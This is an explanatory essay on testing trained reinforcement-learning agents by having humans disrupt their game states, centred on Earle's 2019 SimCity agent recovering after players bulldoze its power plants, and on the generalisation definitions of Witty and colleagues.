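# Testing a Trained Reinforcement-Learning Agent by Letting a Human Attack What It Builds

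## Learned policies, training and test time

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Such agents play Go and StarCraft, steer robots and lay out simulated cities. If a trained agent builds things, a person can test it by destroying part of what it has built while the agent is still running, then watching what it does next. Earle (2019), in *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, describes players doing this to a city-building agent by bulldozing its power plants, after which the agent was likely to improve on its original city.

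A very small game, a simplified relative of SimCity, is enough to introduce the terms needed to judge such a result. The board starts as a row of five empty tiles. On each turn the agent puts one structure on one tile, replacing whatever was there: a power plant (P), a residential zone (Z) or a road (R). A zone has power if it is next to a plant or another powered zone; roads do not carry power. A powered zone houses one unit of people, or three if it is also next to a road, while an unpowered zone houses nobody. The reward after each turn equals the population, and the game ends after ten turns.

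The *state* is the situation the agent faces, which here is the arrangement of the board. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible boards. An *action* is a choice of tile and structure, so there are fifteen. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish. The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected total reward from that state onwards if the policy picks every action. In longer games, programmers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 fifteen steps away is worth 0.86. This game doesn't need discounting because it has only ten turns.

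Suppose the agent has learned to put a plant on tile one, then zones on tiles two to five from left to right, and then to keep putting a zone on tile five, which changes nothing. The result is `P Z Z Z Z`, with a population of four. The rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 4 on each of the five remaining turns, for a total of 30. `R Z P Z R` houses six, and an agent that builds it in a good order (plant, zone, road, zone, road) collects 44, so the first agent is less competent than it looks.

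A table could hold a policy for 1,024 boards. Earle's agents mostly trained on a patch of 16 × 16 tiles with many more kinds of structure, which allows too many possible maps for any table. Instead, a neural network computes the action from the map, and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine the policy.

During *training*, a learning algorithm changes those weights. Earle used a standard one, advantage actor-critic, in which the network produces action probabilities for the current state and an estimate of the state's value. After a step, the algorithm adds the reward to the estimated value of the new state. It makes the action more probable in future if this sum is higher than its estimate for the old state, and less probable if the sum is lower.

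*Inference*, or test time, means running the policy with the training algorithm switched off and the weights fixed. The agent can still react to events, because its input is the board and a different board can produce a different action, but it cannot learn from them. Unless the network carries a memory from step to step, the same board will produce the same action, or the same probabilities, however badly that action went last time. Some networks have such a memory, which changes during inference even though the weights do not. Earle's network had none, so the map was its only record of the past.

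### What the training objective leaves open

Training searches for a policy with a high score on one quantity:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p_0}\left[V^\pi(s_0)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which an episode begins, $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. In the small game every episode begins with an empty board, so $J$ is the value of the empty board, which is 30 for the routine above.

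The routine passes through six boards, from the empty one to `P Z Z Z Z`. The policy's choices on the other 1,018 boards have no effect on $J$. Since each board allows fifteen actions, 15¹⁰¹⁸ deterministic policies share the routine's behaviour on those six boards, and all of them score exactly 30.

The same holds for any game and any policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, make use of a known identity, the performance difference lemma, for two policies π and π′ that start from the same state:

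$$(1-\gamma)\left[V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi'}(s_0)\right] = \sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a)$$

The term $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of time that π spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that π takes action $a$ there. The advantage $A^{\pi'}(s,a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once and then following π′, compared with following π′ throughout. If the two policies agree in every state that π visits, π takes the same actions there as π′ would, so the advantages average to zero and the scores are equal. States that π never visits don't affect the result because $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero for them.

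States that π never visits are also missing from the learning signal. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the derivative of $J$ with respect to the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $d^{\pi}(s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and following π afterwards. The derivative is zero wherever $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero, so the gradient does not correct bad entries for those states.

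In practice, however, an agent in training picks its actions partly at random, especially early on, so it visits boards that its finished policy would avoid, though these have little influence once they become rare. Also, unlike a table, a network uses the same weights for all boards, so an adjustment made for one board alters the output on every other. Behaviour on the 1,018 remaining boards is therefore a by-product of learning on the visited ones. That behaviour may be good if the weights have come to reflect something like "zones need power, and roads raise density", or useless if they reflect only "when four tiles are full, fill the fifth".

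A policy can be good in every state without scoring lower, because by a classical theorem some policy is best from every starting state at once. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a table of action probabilities, in its usual softmax form and with exact gradients, converges to such a policy if every state has some probability of being a starting state in training. They leave open what happens when some states are never starting states, as in training that always starts from an empty map.

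### Two meanings of "local optimum"

Earle uses "local optimum" for two different things. The first is a phase of training in which agents kept placing a single nuclear plant amid a field of houses. The second is a finished city that a trained agent has stopped improving until somebody bulldozes its power plants. Here, *training optimum* means the first and *stable layout* means the second.

A training optimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change raises the score $J$. The learning algorithm changes the weights in small steps to raise $J$. Agarwal and colleagues show that $J$ is not generally a concave function of the weights, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that for many common kinds of policy the algorithm provably ends at a local optimum, which may not be the best one.

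Training can also stall because the gradient is nearly zero, even when the policy is far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues construct a corridor of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and a policy that steps forward with a probability below one quarter at each state. For H = 600, their bounds put the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹ while the policy falls short of the best one by at least 75, on a scale with a maximum of 601. A flat learning curve may therefore mean that the policy is nearly optimal, or that it seldom visits the states where it could learn something better.

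A stable layout is a fact about the map. With the weights fixed, a deterministic policy and its environment form a closed loop, which Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write as

$$s_{k+1} = T(s_k, \pi(s_k))$$

where $T$ gives the next state from the current state and action. Each state determines the next, and sooner or later the sequence may arrive somewhere that it does not leave. In the small game `P Z Z Z Z` leads to itself. The layout does not have to be good for this to happen, or even hard to improve: a single road on tile five would lift the population from four to five. The policy just does not place it.

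Settled behaviour can also be a repeating cycle. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that trained policies with memory fall into such cycles together with their environments and return to them after a perturbation. One of Earle's cities, built by a network without memory, alternated between abandoned and populous.

Now let a player bulldoze the plant after turn six. The board becomes `· Z Z Z Z`, which the routine never produces by itself, so its score says nothing about what comes next. Here are three of the many policies that score 30:

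| Policy | What it does on `· Z Z Z Z` | Final board | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Puts the plant back | `P Z Z Z Z` | 4 |
| Road-building | Puts a road on tile five, then a plant on tile one | `P Z Z Z R` | 5 |
| Idle | Puts a zone on tile five, again and again | `· Z Z Z Z` | 0 |

The road-building policy ends with a better city than the one the player damaged, although it collects 15 in the four remaining turns, compared with 16 for the replacing policy. The damaged city is already a stable layout under the idle policy.

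The weights did not change in any of these cases. The disruption moved the map to a different point of the loop, and the fixed policy continued from there. Since $J$ depends only on the weights, a policy that was at a training optimum before the bulldozing is still at that optimum afterwards. In a new episode, the road-building policy will again build `P Z Z Z Z` and collect 30.

Interference during training can change the agent's weights, because the algorithm learns from whatever happens on the map. When a player kept laying roads beside the houses while Earle's agents were still learning, the agents appeared to pick up the habit, and they left the lone-plant phase sooner than others did. Those agents escaped a training optimum. When an agent builds a better city after an attack at inference, it has instead escaped a stable layout, and it may have done so using only what its weights already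 contained.

### What undisturbed play can show

The three policies play the same ten turns every time they start from an empty board, so running a thousand more episodes would reveal nothing new. Starting from random boards would reveal more of their behavior, but only in the situations those boards lead to.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testing on data held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, is misleading in reinforcement learning because the agent's own policy determines what data it gathers. A policy can pass such a test while performing well on only a very small part of the game. Their main example is an agent that had learned Amidar, an arcade game in which the player earns points by tracing every line segment on a grid. Filling in one segment beforehand cut the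 agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing.

A perfect score in training does not rule this out. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a game in which the agent must reach the centre of a cross. It had four training levels, each with its own starting point and background colour. Along the best routes, colour alone predicted the right move. Agents trained with a common algorithm, PPO, solved all four levels perfectly, then failed on a new level with a white background. They had most likely learned a *shortcut*, a cue that earns reward in training but is not what the task requires. When training also covered the other positions in each level, colour alone no longer predicted the right move, and the agents did much better on the white level. Watching the two kinds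 of agent play the four original levels would not have shown which was which.

Nasir and Zenati studied the closed loop of policy and environment. They ran a trained policy for landing a simulated spacecraft from many starting positions and recorded where the runs ended up. Some reached the landing pad. Many others collected in looping patterns away from it, and the combined density of these clusters was 3.9 times the peak density at the pad. Runs restarted from the clusters never reached the pad. The same measures were zero for policies that balance a pendulum or drive a car out of a valley, so the method does not find traps in every policy. The lander result covers only one slice of the possible states, since Nasir and Zenati varied position and held speed and tilt at zero. It still shows that a trained policy can have traps that a run from a convenient starting point could miss.

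A *general policy* acts well even in states it would not reach by itself. A narrow policy can have the same score, so someone has to put the agent in such a state to tell the two apart. Witty and colleagues mention passing control back and forth between the agent and a human user as one way to do this. A player who bulldozes a power plant does roughly that, without changing the agent's weights or the rules of the game. The player wants to know whether the agent can build a working city from a map that its own play would not have produced, or whether its good score depended on following one route to one layout.

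## Attacking a city-building agent: how it works and what happened

Earle built gym-city, the software in which players bulldozed power plants, to study whether an agent trained on a small map can build a city on a larger one. Earle presented it in 2019 at a workshop on experimental AI in games. Most of the paper covers the design of the neural network. Only one paragraph describes the attacks on power plants, as an example of what a person can do through the interface.

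### The game and what the agent receives

gym-city connects an agent to Micropolis, the open-source version of the first SimCity, which came out in 1989. The map is a square grid of tiles. Players place power plants, power lines, roads, rail, parks, police and fire stations, stadiums and airports, and they mark out zones for housing, commerce or industry. They do not put up houses or factories themselves. Buildings appear in a zone, grow or fall empty according to the rules of the simulation.

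A zone cannot develop without power, which flows from a plant through touching zones, buildings and power lines. Bare roads do not carry it, according to Hallucinating Splines' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a website where AI programs run Micropolis cities. Earle's agents mostly did without power lines by placing each new zone next to a powered one. One plant could then power a large block of zones, so a player who bulldozed the plant would black out the whole block.

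A single road tile beside a residential zone almost always turns low-rise housing into high-rise, even if the road leads nowhere. Hallucinating Splines gives a stricter rule, that a zone will not grow at all without a road beside it, but Earle's agents got some low-density housing without roads. The agents also played at an unusually high speed. In *Porting to gtk3 / Playing with a neural network*, an online discussion with the Micropolis developer Don Hopkins, Earle wondered whether that speed was masking the extra growth that traffic normally brings. What the agents learned about roads may therefore hold only for this version of the game.

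The game also tracks demand for each type of zone, which depends partly on the balance of housing and jobs. The version behind Hallucinating Splines caps residential demand above a population of 500 if the city has no stadium, commercial demand above 100 if it has no airport, and industrial demand above 70 if it has no seaport. A layout that works on a small map may run into these limits on a larger one.

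The agent receives the map as a stack of grids, called channels, each holding one kind of information about every tile. Some channels carry a single city-wide number, repeated on every tile. The right-hand column below follows from the rules of the game, for a player who bulldozes a city's only power plant:

| Channel | Scope | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Type of structure | Each tile | Changes where the plant stood |
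| Powered or not | Each tile | Switches off across the city |
| Population density | Each tile | Falls as buildings empty |
| Traffic density | Each tile | Falls if traffic dries up |
| Total population | Whole city | Falls |
| Residential, commercial and industrial demand | Whole city | Shifts as the balance of the city changes |

The power channel matters because some of Earle's networks had a small *receptive field*, the area of the map that can influence the network's choice at one tile. The two simplest networks pass the map through a 5 × 5 filter and then a 3 × 3 filter, so their choice at a tile depends only on the 7 × 7 square around it and the city-wide numbers. A plant twenty tiles away is outside that square, but the network can still respond to its loss because the power channel shows that zones inside the square have lost power. Earle's main design, a deeper "fractal" network,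 has a receptive field of up to 33 × 33.

At each step the agent chooses one tile and what to put there. Earle lists thirteen kinds of structure, and the agent can also place land or water, so it has about 3,840 possible actions on a 16 × 16 map and 15,360 on a 32 × 32 map. The network applies the same filters everywhere on the map, so the same weights can run on either size.

The game engine then advances by 100 ticks before the agent builds again. Hallucinating Splines puts a month at 64 ticks, so this is about seven weeks of game time. Earle chose such a long step to help the agent learn. Early in training the agent builds almost at random, and with a shorter step it would often overwrite a promising zone before anybody moved in.

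The reward at each step is the city's population, plus a bonus for the number of different types of populated zone. The agent has practically unlimited money and cannot change taxes or service budgets. Building a new power plant after an attack therefore uses only one turn.

Each training game started on an empty 16 × 16 patch. On a smaller patch, the agent was too unlikely to build a zone next to a power plant by chance and earn its first reward. Earle ran 96 games in parallel, and a training run took about a day on one graphics card. The finished agents played on larger maps without further training.

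### A player's edit, step by step

A person can watch the city in a window and build or bulldoze at any time. The same click has very different effects during training and during inference.

During training, the program puts the player's build in a queue. At its next turn the agent executes that build in place of the action it had drawn from its own probabilities. The engine runs for 100 ticks and returns a reward, and the learning algorithm treats the build as the agent's own choice. In simplified form, the update to the weights θ is

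$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where $a$ is now the player's action, $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the network's own estimate of value. The agent therefore becomes more or less likely to repeat the player's build, depending on how well it turned out.

This gives the player a surprising amount of influence over rare actions. In a policy of the usual softmax form, drawing action $a$ once shifts its raw score in proportion to $1 - \pi(a|s)$ times the bracket. When the agent acts alone, it draws $a$ only a fraction $\pi(a|s)$ of the time, so the average shift per step from drawing it is smaller by that factor. When a player supplies the action, that factor no longer applies. An untrained agent that spreads its choices evenly over 3,840 actions would put a road on one particular tile about once in 3,840 steps. A player can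 put one there on the next turn, and the action's score then shifts by the full amount.

If a player bulldozed power plants during training, the algorithm would attribute the bulldozing to the agent. The agent would get some practice at rebuilding, but it would also learn that removing a plant is a bad move, which is different from learning to recover when someone else removes one.

At inference, nothing enters a learning algorithm. As Earle explains in *Porting to gtk3 / Playing with a neural network*, the agent keeps its own copy of the map, so the interface has to notify it of each human edit. Without that notice it would go on building for a city that no longer existed. After the notice, the sequence is short:

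1. The player bulldozes the plant.
2. The program updates the agent's copy of the map.
3. At its next turn the network receives the new channels and computes an action with the same weights as before.
4. The engine runs for another 100 ticks, and the network receives the result.

No channel records that an attack took place, and the network has no memory, so any rebuilding must be its response to a city that has zones but no power.

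### What followed the attacks on power plants

The attacks were a response to the agents' failures on maps larger than the training patch. Earle found that agents often built in only a small part of these maps. Others filled the map but left large areas without power, or followed some other plan that only partly worked.

Players then bulldozed the power plants in such cities or replaced them with other structures. When the agent went on to build a better city, it first laid new zones, put roads beside zones and connected structures to the power grid. It then installed a new plant, and the city became stable again.

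Rebuilding the power plant first would have been the quickest way to restore the old city. At the pace described above, a dozen builds before the new plant would take about a year and a half of game time, and the whole city would be without power throughout. Most buildings would be empty by then. The new plant would then power a city with a different layout, and people would move into that city instead.

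Earle hedges each claim differently. Agents "often" built poor cities on large maps, and improvement after an attack was "likely", though Earle did not count successes. Earle's broader conclusion is that a human adversary can "sometimes" bring out the part of a policy that works at any scale by forcing the agent to explore beyond local optima.

Earle does not report how many cities players attacked, how many of them improved, or by how much their populations rose, and does not define "improve". The players chose when to strike and which plants to remove. Earle also did not run the same city onwards without an attack to see whether it would have changed anyway.

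The one published picture of an attacked city also does not quite match the description. It shows a 32 × 32 map on which an agent trained at 16 × 16 played deterministically, always taking its most probable action. A player had intervened "minimally", deleting power plants to encourage exploration. This is the city that swings between abandoned and populous, so it did not settle into a better layout in the ordinary sense.

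The attack may not have caused the swings. Earle writes that the agents could keep populations stable on small maps but could not manage demand on larger ones, where population fluctuated violently. These fluctuations make an attack's effect hard to measure, because comparing the population before and after could show a large gain or a large loss depending on when it was counted.

Two early demonstrations in *Porting to gtk3 / Playing with a neural network* come closest to comparing cities built with and without human interference. In one, a person interacts with a network from early in its training. The other shows a similar network, which Earle describes as "without my bullying it". But the second network had trained for longer, so any difference between the two cities could come from the extra training.

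The paragraph establishes that such an improvement, as Earle judged it, can happen, but how often and why are unknown. The agent may have drawn on general knowledge of how cities work, or the damage may simply have given it more turns and a cleared site.

### Roads placed during training

The other intervention took place during training. A player kept placing roads, and the agents left the lone-plant phase sooner than other agents did. Earle describes the cities of that phase as patches of low-density housing that come and go.

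Later work clarifies why the lack of roads held the 2019 agents back. In *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021) trained a new SimCity agent to reach whatever residential population a user asked for. To get the largest populations, it packed residential zones tightly around a single power plant and placed separate road tiles beside them. The layout in which the 2019 agents got stuck was close to a very good one for housing, but it lacked roads. A road helps only if the agent happens to place it next to a powered zone.

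A player's influence over rare actions should be greatest in this situation. The player repeatedly makes the unlikely build, density rises, and the algorithm credits the agent. This explanation is plausible, but Earle's evidence is again limited. The observation comes from testing the interactive feature, and there are no learning curves to show how much sooner the agents escaped. The more successful agents also discovered roads without human help, so some of the difference could be luck.

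The window also shows only one of the games running in parallel. If the run used 96 games, as Earle's main experiments did, the player affected about one per cent of the agent's experience. That could still be enough, since an untrained agent would almost never produce a steady run of well-placed roads in the other 95 games. A fair test would therefore need several training runs with a player and several without.

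### Decoy wires in the Power Puzzle

Earle also built a small game inside Micropolis to test whether agents could connect distant structures. Each episode of the Power Puzzle begins by placing one to five residential zones at random, then a nuclear plant. The agent can build only power lines and cannot overwrite anything. Its reward at each step is the population, so it does best by connecting every zone quickly. The ideal solution is a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of power lines that joins all the zones and the plant.

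A network with a 7 × 7 receptive field cannot plan a direct line between a plant and a zone if they are too far apart to fit within that field. At best, it can extend wires blindly until one comes near a zone. Earle found that the fractal network, which has a larger receptive field, did better than the two simple ones. Extending wires blindly still worked quite well on small maps, so a decent score did not prove that an agent was planning a route.

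A player who placed one or two wires next to a power source could make the agent keep building in that direction until it came close enough to a zone to connect to it or reached the edge of the map. This could lead agents away from the nearest zone, especially on larger maps.

Unlike in the city game, the player destroyed nothing and the agent did worse. Its behaviour fits a *shortcut*, "continue the wire that is already there". This habit would usually be harmless in undisturbed play, because the agent placed every wire itself, often for a good reason. When someone else places a wire, the agent would still tend to continue it, even without a good reason to. A player can also use this habit to help the agent, by pointing a wire towards a distant zone.

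The agent cannot remove the decoy, a false wire, but the rules still let it reach a solution by starting another wire elsewhere. Continuing the false wire is therefore a fault in the policy's choices.

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Automated City-Planning via Dynamic RL in Micropolis*, Hashim (2023) returned to the puzzle with a different kind of network. It takes the whole map as one long list of numbers, so every tile can influence every choice. When Hashim rewarded population and connections, as Earle's game had, the agent did no better than random play. It began to learn when Hashim ended each episode once all the zones had power and gave a reward at the end for finishing quickly.

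Even then the agent used few wires when zones were close to the plant but overbuilt when they were distant, laying whole networks. In one game it connected a zone through another zone, although a single wire from the plant would have been enough. Hashim suggests that the agent may prefer to extend existing connections. If so, a narrow receptive field cannot be the only cause of wire-following, because this network did not have one. Hashim did not place decoy wires, so the link between this preference and wire-following remains a guess.

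### New branches and oscillators in the Game of Life

Earle's third environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. In Earle's version, each cell has a 20 per cent chance of starting alive. The agent brings one cell to life per tick, and its reward is the number of living cells.

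The agents learned to work around the chaotic activity already on the board. They branched out from living cells, drew a few long paths across the board and then filled in the gaps with structures that stay still. Larger boards started with more activity, which hampered the agents. When Earle started those boards with fewer living cells, the agents could use the same strategy.

Earle reports that when a player added a living cell next to one of the agent's structures, the agent often built a new branch there immediately. As in the Power Puzzle, it extended what someone else had added. This habit could be useful here, because the agent fills the board by building new branches, but Earle does not say whether the extra branches raised the population.

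Players could also use the rules of the game against the agent. In one of Earle's demonstrations, a player sabotages an agent on an enlarged board using oscillators, patterns that cycle indefinitely. The simplest is a row of three live cells, which flips between horizontal and vertical at every tick. An oscillator beside a still structure keeps changing how many live neighbours the structure's cells have, which can kill cells or create new ones.

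An oscillator is a harsher disruption than a bulldozed power plant because it keeps going without the player, while the agent can add only one cell per tick. After a plant is bulldozed, the agent has the map largely to itself. An agent could therefore be good at repairing a single loss and still fail against continuing damage. The demonstration shows that sabotage was possible, but there is no measure of how much population the agent lost.

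### Later Micropolis agents

No published work appears to have repeated the power-plant attack on Earle's agent or a later one. However, several projects have trained agents on the same game, and some of their findings are relevant to the original result.

The 2021 agent comes from Earle's own later research. Besides the map, it receives a signal that depends on the difference between the target population $g$ and the current population $s_t$. For a single target,

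$$c_t = \operatorname{sign}(g - s_t), \qquad r_t = |g - s_{t-1}| - |g - s_t|$$

The signal $c_t$ is +1 if the city should grow, −1 if it should shrink and 0 if it is on target. The reward $r_t$ is the amount by which the last step closed the gap to the target. Earle and colleagues trained their generators with one set of targets per episode, but found that the generators could adapt when a user changed the targets during a long run, which is also a disruption, though of the goal instead of the map.

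Bulldozing a power plant in such a city would push the population below its target and turn the signal to +1. The agent could then read directly from the signal that the city had to grow, whereas the 2019 agent had to work this out from the other channels. Earle and colleagues did not report trying this.

They found that the agent produced many different cities when the target was low, but only a handful of layouts when it was high. They attributed this partly to training that nearly always began with no population, so the agent encountered populous layouts only late in learning. They suggested starting some episodes from partly built cities. This might also prepare an agent for an attack, because a city that has just lost its power plant is partly built.

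Hashim made the most direct attempt to build on gym-city. The custom networks in the final version of Earle's code did not work, and Hashim could not recreate the earlier level of performance. After an exchange with Earle, Hashim switched to a standard library of learning algorithms. Hashim, working independently, therefore had no agent comparable to Earle's to attack. This failure does not refute the 2019 observations, since the networks, software and rewards were all different by the end.

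Hashim also trained the agents without human interference. Micropolis has built-in disasters, such as fires, earthquakes and monster attacks. Hashim left these out too, but noted that they could push agents to learn prevention and recovery.

Roads were again the hardest part. With a reward for population and variety of zones, the agent built rows of zones with power plants between them, but it left empty gaps where roads could have gone. Hashim then added a score of +1 for each road tile next to a zone or building and −1 for each other road tile. Rewards alone never produced a working road network, so Hashim eventually supplied a grid of roads at the start of each episode. Hashim wanted connected streets, a harder goal than the lone road tiles that were enough for Earle's agents. Still, the difficulty makes it more plausible that a player laying roads could have saved an agent much searching.

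One of Hashim's results is an accidental test of an altered map. An agent that had trained without a road grid started a game with one. It built over most of the grid and placed too many power plants, although roads would have allowed denser housing. Agents that had trained with a grid and an extra reward for roads left it mostly intact. Hashim shows this in a single picture, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, the first agent failed to use a better starting map than it was used to, whereas in Earle's story a changed map led to a better city.

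CAAD.XYZ, a group working on computer-based architectural design, describes "AI mayors" in an undated abstract titled *An AlphaGo Moment for Urban Simulation*. These agents learn to respond to crime, pollution and disasters, among other things. According to the abstract, they achieve higher growth and better long-term stability than random or rule-based players. It gives no figures for recovery and mentions no attacks by people.

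By 2026 language models were also running Micropolis cities. Andrew Dunn built Hallucinating Splines, a site where AI agents read the state of a city and send commands to zone land, build roads or set taxes. The site listed 307 registered mayors and 1,399 cities. It excludes human players by design, so no human bulldozes part of a city to see what happens. Dunn has built a hidden command that triggers disasters, and has suggested a mode in which agents could earn the right to trigger one in a rival's city.

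An attack on one of these cities would test something different from Earle's. A language model can keep its earlier commands and observations in its context, the text it works from, so it could detect that a plant had vanished, which Earle's network could not do. The site also offers optional tools that clear rubble after a disaster, wire zones to the nearest power source and connect them to roads. If those were switched on, they would account for part of any recovery.

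The tools for a proper repetition exist. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used Micropolis to test how well language models predict events in simulated worlds. They paused 15 of the game's ready-made cities at game years 20 and 30, then ran each of the 30 snapshots forward 1,000 times with different random seeds, with disasters on and no mayor. The share of runs in which an event occurs is a good estimate of its probability.

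The models were given only a written report on each city and its history. All 24 overestimated the chance of rare events, with average forecasts of 5 to 30 per cent for events that happened in 1.5 per cent of runs. This is not direct evidence about human players, but it is a reason to count outcomes instead of relying on an impression of what a city would have done.

Lee and colleagues went further with a different simulator, a model of an epidemic, and compared replays with and without a vaccination campaign. The same design would suit gym-city. A researcher could save a city just before an attack, run the agent many times with the power plant and many times without it, and compare the populations. Lee and colleagues had no agent building in their Micropolis cities, so their replays contain no recovery of this kind.

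## What makes a policy general, and how altered game states test it

An agent that recovers from an attack gives little evidence of a general policy if the attack left a map the agent often produces by itself, and much more if the agent could never have met that map in training. Witty and colleagues turned this idea into definitions in 2018. Later experiments on Atari games use much the same method. They change something about the game, leave the agent's weights alone, and compare the scores.

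### Three kinds of state

The definitions are relative to one trained policy π, so the same state can be on-policy for one agent and off-policy for another. *On-policy states* are those the agent reaches with more than some tiny probability α when it follows π from a normal start. *Off-policy states* are those it doesn't reach in this way but some other policy would. *Unreachable states* are valid states that no policy reaches from a normal start. A state is valid if the rules of the game determine what happens next. A screen of random pixels is not a state of any Atari game, and an agent shouldn't be expected to handle one.

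In the five-tile game, the routine's six boards are on-policy. The other 1,018 are off-policy but reachable, because an agent can fill the tiles in any order. For instance, it gets `· Z Z Z Z` if it never builds on tile one. Since every board is reachable, an example of an unreachable state has to include the turn counter. A finished city with all ten turns left is a sensible position, but no agent can reach it because building a city takes turns.

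| Kind of state | Name for good performance there | Example in the five-tile game |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Repetition | `P Z Z · ·` after turn three |
| Off-policy | Interpolation | `· Z Z Z Z` after turn six |
| Unreachable | Extrapolation | `P Z Z Z Z` before turn one |

"Good performance" has a precise meaning here. For off-policy and unreachable states, the agent has to meet two conditions in every state $s$ of the set and for every action $a$:

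$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

Here $q_\pi(s,a)$ means the same as the earlier $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected total from taking $a$ and then following π. The network's prediction of that total is $\hat{q}(s,a)$, and $q^*(s,a)$ is the total if perfect play follows action $a$. The tolerances δ and β are small numbers the tester chooses. The conditions for on-policy states are the same, but with the value of the state, $v(s)$, in place of $q(s,a)$.

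The first condition is about prediction and the second is about skill. In the second, both totals start with the same action, so the gap between them comes entirely from later choices. Since the condition covers every action, including terrible ones, the agent must be able to recover from a bad first move.

One can work out the skill gap by hand in the five-tile game. Suppose the player has bulldozed the plant and left `· Z Z Z Z` with four turns to go. Perfect play collects 20 by putting a plant on tile three and then roads on tiles one and five. The replacing policy falls 4 short of that, the road-building policy 5 and the idle policy the full 20. A tolerance of 10 separates the idle policy from the other two. A tolerance of 4.5 would pass the replacing policy, which restores the old city, and fail the road-building policy, which builds a better one, because the game ends before the better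 city makes up for the turns spent building it. With six turns left, the road-building policy would have the smaller gap.

Repetition is also harder to achieve than its name suggests, because it requires skill as well as reliably repeating a routine. From the empty board, all three policies end 14 short of perfect play, so they fail the skill condition there for any reasonable β. An agent stuck at a training optimum will often fail it too.

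Witty and colleagues point out that an agent can meet two of these definitions by memorising. If it stores its values in a table and explores until it has visited every reachable state many times, it can satisfy repetition and interpolation at any tolerance, yet most people would not say that it generalises. Of the three definitions, only extrapolation rules it out. A tester often has no record of an agent's training episodes, so an off-policy state may be one that the agent met in training and later learned to avoid.

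The vocabulary is not standard. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" to describe how an agent performs across environment settings, such as those that govern how a simulated cart or walking robot moves. For them, an agent interpolates if it does well at settings similar to those it trained on, and extrapolates if it does well at more extreme ones. They found that two ordinary algorithms interpolated fairly well after training on varied settings, and generalised better than two schemes designed for the purpose. Bulldozing a power plant tests neither in this sense, because it leaves the game's rules and settings unchanged.

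### What replaces perfect play

A computer can solve the five-tile game exactly. Nobody can do this for Amidar or SimCity, so $q^*$ is unknown and nobody can check the skill condition directly. Witty and colleagues used two quantities that they could measure by running the agent:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s), \qquad \text{TAR}_\pi(s) = \text{expected total reward from } s \text{ under } \pi$$

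The value estimate error (VEE) is the difference between the reward the network predicts and the reward the agent goes on to collect. The total accumulated reward (TAR) is a proxy for skill. TAR is a fair way to compare two agents only when they are placed in the same state, because the best possible total is then the same for both. Across different states, a low total may mean that the agent played badly or that little reward was available. Every agent earns nothing in a hopeless state, but VEE can still be informative there because a well-calibrated network would predict roughly nothing.

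To estimate how much reward was available, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered version of Amidar. If the benchmark agent does well where the original agent fails, the alteration can't have made the game impossible. But the benchmark gives only a lower bound on $q^*$, since the benchmark agent may have learned badly too.

The same approach would work for city-building. A researcher could record the value estimate of Earle's network just after an attack and compare it with the reward the agent then collects. An agent trained on cities that have lost their plants could serve as the benchmark.

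### Where a bulldozed power plant belongs

Earle's agents can build over their own structures, including power plants. Some other policy could therefore build the same city and then overwrite the plant, so the damaged map is off-policy but reachable. An agent that overwrote its own plant would see the result only after the engine had run for 100 ticks, whereas a player can attack just before the agent's turn. The first observation after an attack may therefore differ slightly from anything the agent could produce alone, but this difference soon disappears.

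For some agents the damaged map may even be on-policy. An agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution will occasionally build over a plant by accident. If it does so often enough to exceed the threshold α, a player who bulldozes a plant only brings about sooner a state the agent would reach on its own. Agents also build almost at random early in training, so they must have destroyed many plants then. Recovering from a bulldozed plant thus requires interpolation at most, and the agent may already have practiced it during training.

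Using a map larger than the training map is a separate change. No action enlarges the map, so an agent that trains on 16 × 16 tiles can never reach a 32 × 32 city. Whether that city is an unreachable state or a different game depends partly on how the environment is defined. It is an unreachable state if the rules cover maps of every size, but if the environment is only the 16 × 16 game, the larger city is not one of its states, and Witty and colleagues would call this transfer to a new task.

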